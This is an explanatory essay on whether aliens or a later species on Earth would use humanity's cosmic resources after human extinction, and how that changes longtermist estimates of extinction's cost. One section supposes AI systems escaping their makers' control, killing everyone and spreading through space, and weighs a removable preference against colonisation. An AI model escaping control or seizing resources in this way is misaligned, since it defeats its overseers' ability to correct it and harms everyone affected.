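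A causal decision theorist can also end up with a high f by accepting the self-indication assumption, which Finnveden used to reach his figure. Under this rule, which concerns beliefs rather than choices, people should think it more likely that they live in a universe with many observers like them. In the example above, the rule makes the crowded universe 1,000 times as probable as the empty one, which again gives an f of about 0.88. Someone who rejects both the rule and evidential reasoning has much less reason to adopt a high f.

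The 84% is also approximate, because Riché measured areas in pixels on one of Cook's published graphs to get it. His estimate by eye was 82%. He then adjusts for the energy that would be lost before someone else reached the galaxies, which could take up to 40 billion years or more. He guesses there is an even chance that the most useful energy comes from sources that hardly decay over that time, such as dark matter or free hydrogen. Allowing for the other cases, he expects an average loss of about 6%, which lowers f to 79%.

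More uncertainty about how common civilisations are would tend to raise his estimate, because a wider range gives more probability to very crowded universes as well as to empty ones, and the crowded ones contain more of our copies. But this argument is only as convincing as the method of weighting universes by the number of our copies they contain.

### Riché's case for an R near 1

A high f matters only if other civilisations would create value with the resources they take. Riché speculatively guesses that they would create 95% to 99% as much value per unit of resources as humanity would, but uses 90% to be a little cautious. If f is 0.84, human extinction would eliminate 1 − 0.84 × 0.9, or about a quarter, of the value of humanity's future. Preventing it would therefore be worth about a quarter of what many longtermists assume.

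*The Convergent Path to the Stars* adds to Riché's argument from mediocrity. It argues that people know very little about how a civilisation's ancestors affect the value of what it does billions of years later, so we could predict a large difference in value only if humanity were highly abnormal. Riché also thinks that few kinds of species can become spacefaring, so those that do may resemble one another.

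However, two futures can differ in expected value even when both are very uncertain. Suppose a judge thinks the human future has a 10% chance of being worth 1, an alien future has a 1% chance of being worth 1, and each is otherwise worth nothing. R is then 0.1, even though she is very unsure what either civilisation will do. Uncertainty supports parity only if she has no idea which of the two is more likely to produce what she values, and a judge who uses human values does have some idea.

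Riché recognises in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* that similarity could fail if we care only about our own precise values, alien values vary much more widely than human ones, and we succeed in building a future that follows those values of ours. Those are roughly the conditions under which human CEV would come about and a human judge would compare it with alien CEV, so his guess is not an estimate of R.

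Human history doesn't clearly show whether we are unusual. In a passage Riché quotes, Anthony DiGiovanni notes that people have extended moral concern from their own tribes to other humans and partly to animals. But he also lists factory farming, the genocides of the past two centuries, and a degree of planned aggression unique among primates. He concludes that this uncertainty is a reason to work on improving future lives instead of raising or lowering the probability of extinction.

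A critic of the series raised a different objection, that people have some control over humanity's future and none over an alien one. Riché correctly replied that the hypothesis is about how much value to expect from each future, not how much difference we can make. But the objection still matters for deciding what to do, because if people can improve humanity's future, they can make human survival more valuable.

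If Riché were right about both f and similarity, longtermists would have reason to focus less on whether humanity reaches the stars and more on what it would do there. He suggests giving lower priority, on longtermist grounds, to the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Soares, by contrast, doesn't think people should be indifferent to which civilisation gets a particular galaxy. If humanity's share of the universe turned out to be three times an alien neighbour's, he would not give up a third of it to make the shares equal, even though he expects humans to value fairness a great deal.

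### Another species on Earth

Our successors could also evolve on Earth. If humans died out but other complex life survived, another intelligent species would have an estimated one to two billion years to evolve. Riché thinks this could raise f considerably, and it would do so even if we were alone in the universe and even for causal decision theorists. If a new species built a civilisation in 100 million years, most of the galaxies we might have settled would probably still be available.

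If humanity died out, a replacement civilisation might be less likely to evolve than our own history suggests. Human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only about six million years ago, and there is time left for more than a hundred periods of that length. But we were bound to find at least one success in our own past, however unlikely it was. Complex animals also lived on Earth for hundreds of millions of years before one species developed advanced technology, which suggests that the step from clever animal to civilisation may not be easy.

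The probability also depends on what kills us. A virus that infected only humans would leave the other apes alive. An asteroid that killed every large land animal would set evolution back much further, and if the planet became too hot for complex life, no other intelligent species could evolve here.

MacAskill wrote in 2023 that someone could reasonably put the chance of another technological species evolving on Earth after human extinction at 90%, the chance of aliens settling the star systems we would have settled at 90%, and the value of their civilisations at about the same as ours. If the two chances are independent, there is a 99% chance that a new species on Earth or aliens would use the resources we would have used, and extinction would lose only about 1% of the value of the human future. He did not say these estimates were his own.

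To separate Earth's successors from aliens, let e be the probability that another species on Earth builds a civilisation that takes up humanity's whole share, and let Rₑ be its value ratio. If it does not, aliens use a fraction f with ratio Rₐ. The loss is

1 − eRₑ − (1 − e)fRₐ

For example, if e is 0.3, Rₑ is 0.4, f is 0.8 and Rₐ is 0.1, the loss is 1 − 0.12 − 0.056, or about 0.82. Without the possibility of another species on Earth, the loss would be 0.92.

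Rₑ could be higher than Rₐ, because a species that evolved from apes or monkeys would already share much of our emotional life and would also pass through whatever filter makes spacefaring species cooperative. Tomasik is less hopeful. In a 2015 passage that Riché quotes, he says bonobos might have built a more compassionate civilisation than ours, but chimpanzees or killer whales might have built a much less compassionate one. On balance he expects a replacement species to care less about others than humans do, because humans value compassion a lot and another species would probably value something else more.

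Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that any species able to colonise space must have learned to stop fighting, so it might be more peaceful than we are. Tomasik replied that it could keep the peace through authoritarian rule or through fierce loyalty limited to its own group. Either would let the species build spacecraft but do little for creatures outside the group.

### When a civilisation loses control of its AI

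R assumes that each species gets what it wants, but whatever arrives from space may not be following any species' wishes. Soares guesses, wildly by his own account, that a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with AI whose goals are not their own. He would be inclined to guess lower if humanity were not doing so badly. He expects some aliens to be smarter or better coordinated than humans when they reach this stage, and thinks a hive mind could take its time because it would have no rivals to race. One reader thought he was too optimistic, arguing that evolved species would by default wipe themselves out with weapons or diseases, or fall into a barbarism they might never escape, before they built an AI.

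Soares gives odds of 9 to 1 that a universe run by such an AI would be an unconscious "meh" rather than a conscious one, which makes it worth about 0.01 on the first set of values above. If aliens keep control two thirds of the time, the average universe shaped by aliens or their AI is worth 2/3 × 0.23 + 1/3 × 0.01, or about 0.16. The formula for extinction should use this average. One reader gave misaligned AI a 30% chance of producing a weak dystopia, a 60% chance of an unconscious "meh" and a 10% chance of a conscious one. With those odds, the AI's universe would be worth −0.14 and the average would fall to about 0.11. However, the reader was considering AI trained on human data, so the odds may not apply to an AI built by aliens.

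Humanity might also lose control of its AI, which raises the relative expected value of an alien civilisation. Let kₐ be the probability that an alien civilisation keeps control of its AI, and kₕ the probability that humanity does. If universes run by escaped AI are worth nothing, the ratio of the alien civilisation's expected value to humanity's is R × kₐ/kₕ. With R at 0.23 and kₐ at 2/3, this ratio is 0.15 if humanity is certain to keep control, about 0.31 if the chance is one half, and about 1.5 if it is one in ten. In the last case, an alien civilisation would have higher expected value than ours, even though its values would be much worse by our standards.

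In that last case, with f at 0.8, 1 − fR is 1 − 0.8 × 1.5, or about −0.2. This implies that the long-term future would have a higher expected value if humanity went extinct before building an AI that seized galaxies aliens could have used. But the result doesn't hold if R is 0.012, because the ratio is then only 0.08. It also treats humanity's chance of keeping control as fixed. In this example, raising that chance from 10% to 20% would double the expected value of the human future without requiring human extinction.

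The loss therefore depends heavily on the cause of extinction. After a pandemic, the galaxies stay available to whoever comes next. An AI that kills everyone and then spreads through space would take humanity's whole share, so f is close to 0 and the loss is close to 1, whatever R is. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* proposes giving early AI systems a preference against colonising space, which people could remove later if the systems proved controllable. If such a system escaped anyway, it might leave the galaxies available to others. This precaution has little value if R is tiny, and nobody knows whether the preference would survive in a system that had already failed to do what its makers wanted.

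### If the human future might be bad

Anyone who expects the human future to have negative value cannot use R, but can subtract instead. Let H be the expected value of a universe settled by humanity, and A the expected value of the same resources if controlled by whoever would replace us. Survival is better than extinction by H − fA.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the implications with two imaginary people. Chris expects human expansion into space to be good. If H is 1, A is 0.5 and f is 0.8, the benefit of survival falls from 1 to 0.6 (1 − 0.8 × 0.5). Ana expects human expansion to do more harm than good, so H is −1 for her, and at first she sees no longtermist reason to prevent extinction. But if she thinks our replacements would do 50% more harm than we would, A is −1.5, and with the same f, survival is better than extinction by 0.2 (−1 + 0.8 × 1.5).

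The prospect of other civilisations makes Chris somewhat less worried about extinction, and it leads Ana to prefer human survival to extinction. The two authors think the adjustment should usually be larger for pessimists, so someone evenly divided between the two views should become more in favour of preventing extinction. Ana's conclusion depends on aliens being sufficiently worse than humans. If she expected them to do only 10% more harm than we would, fA would be −0.88, and she would still consider survival slightly worse than extinction.
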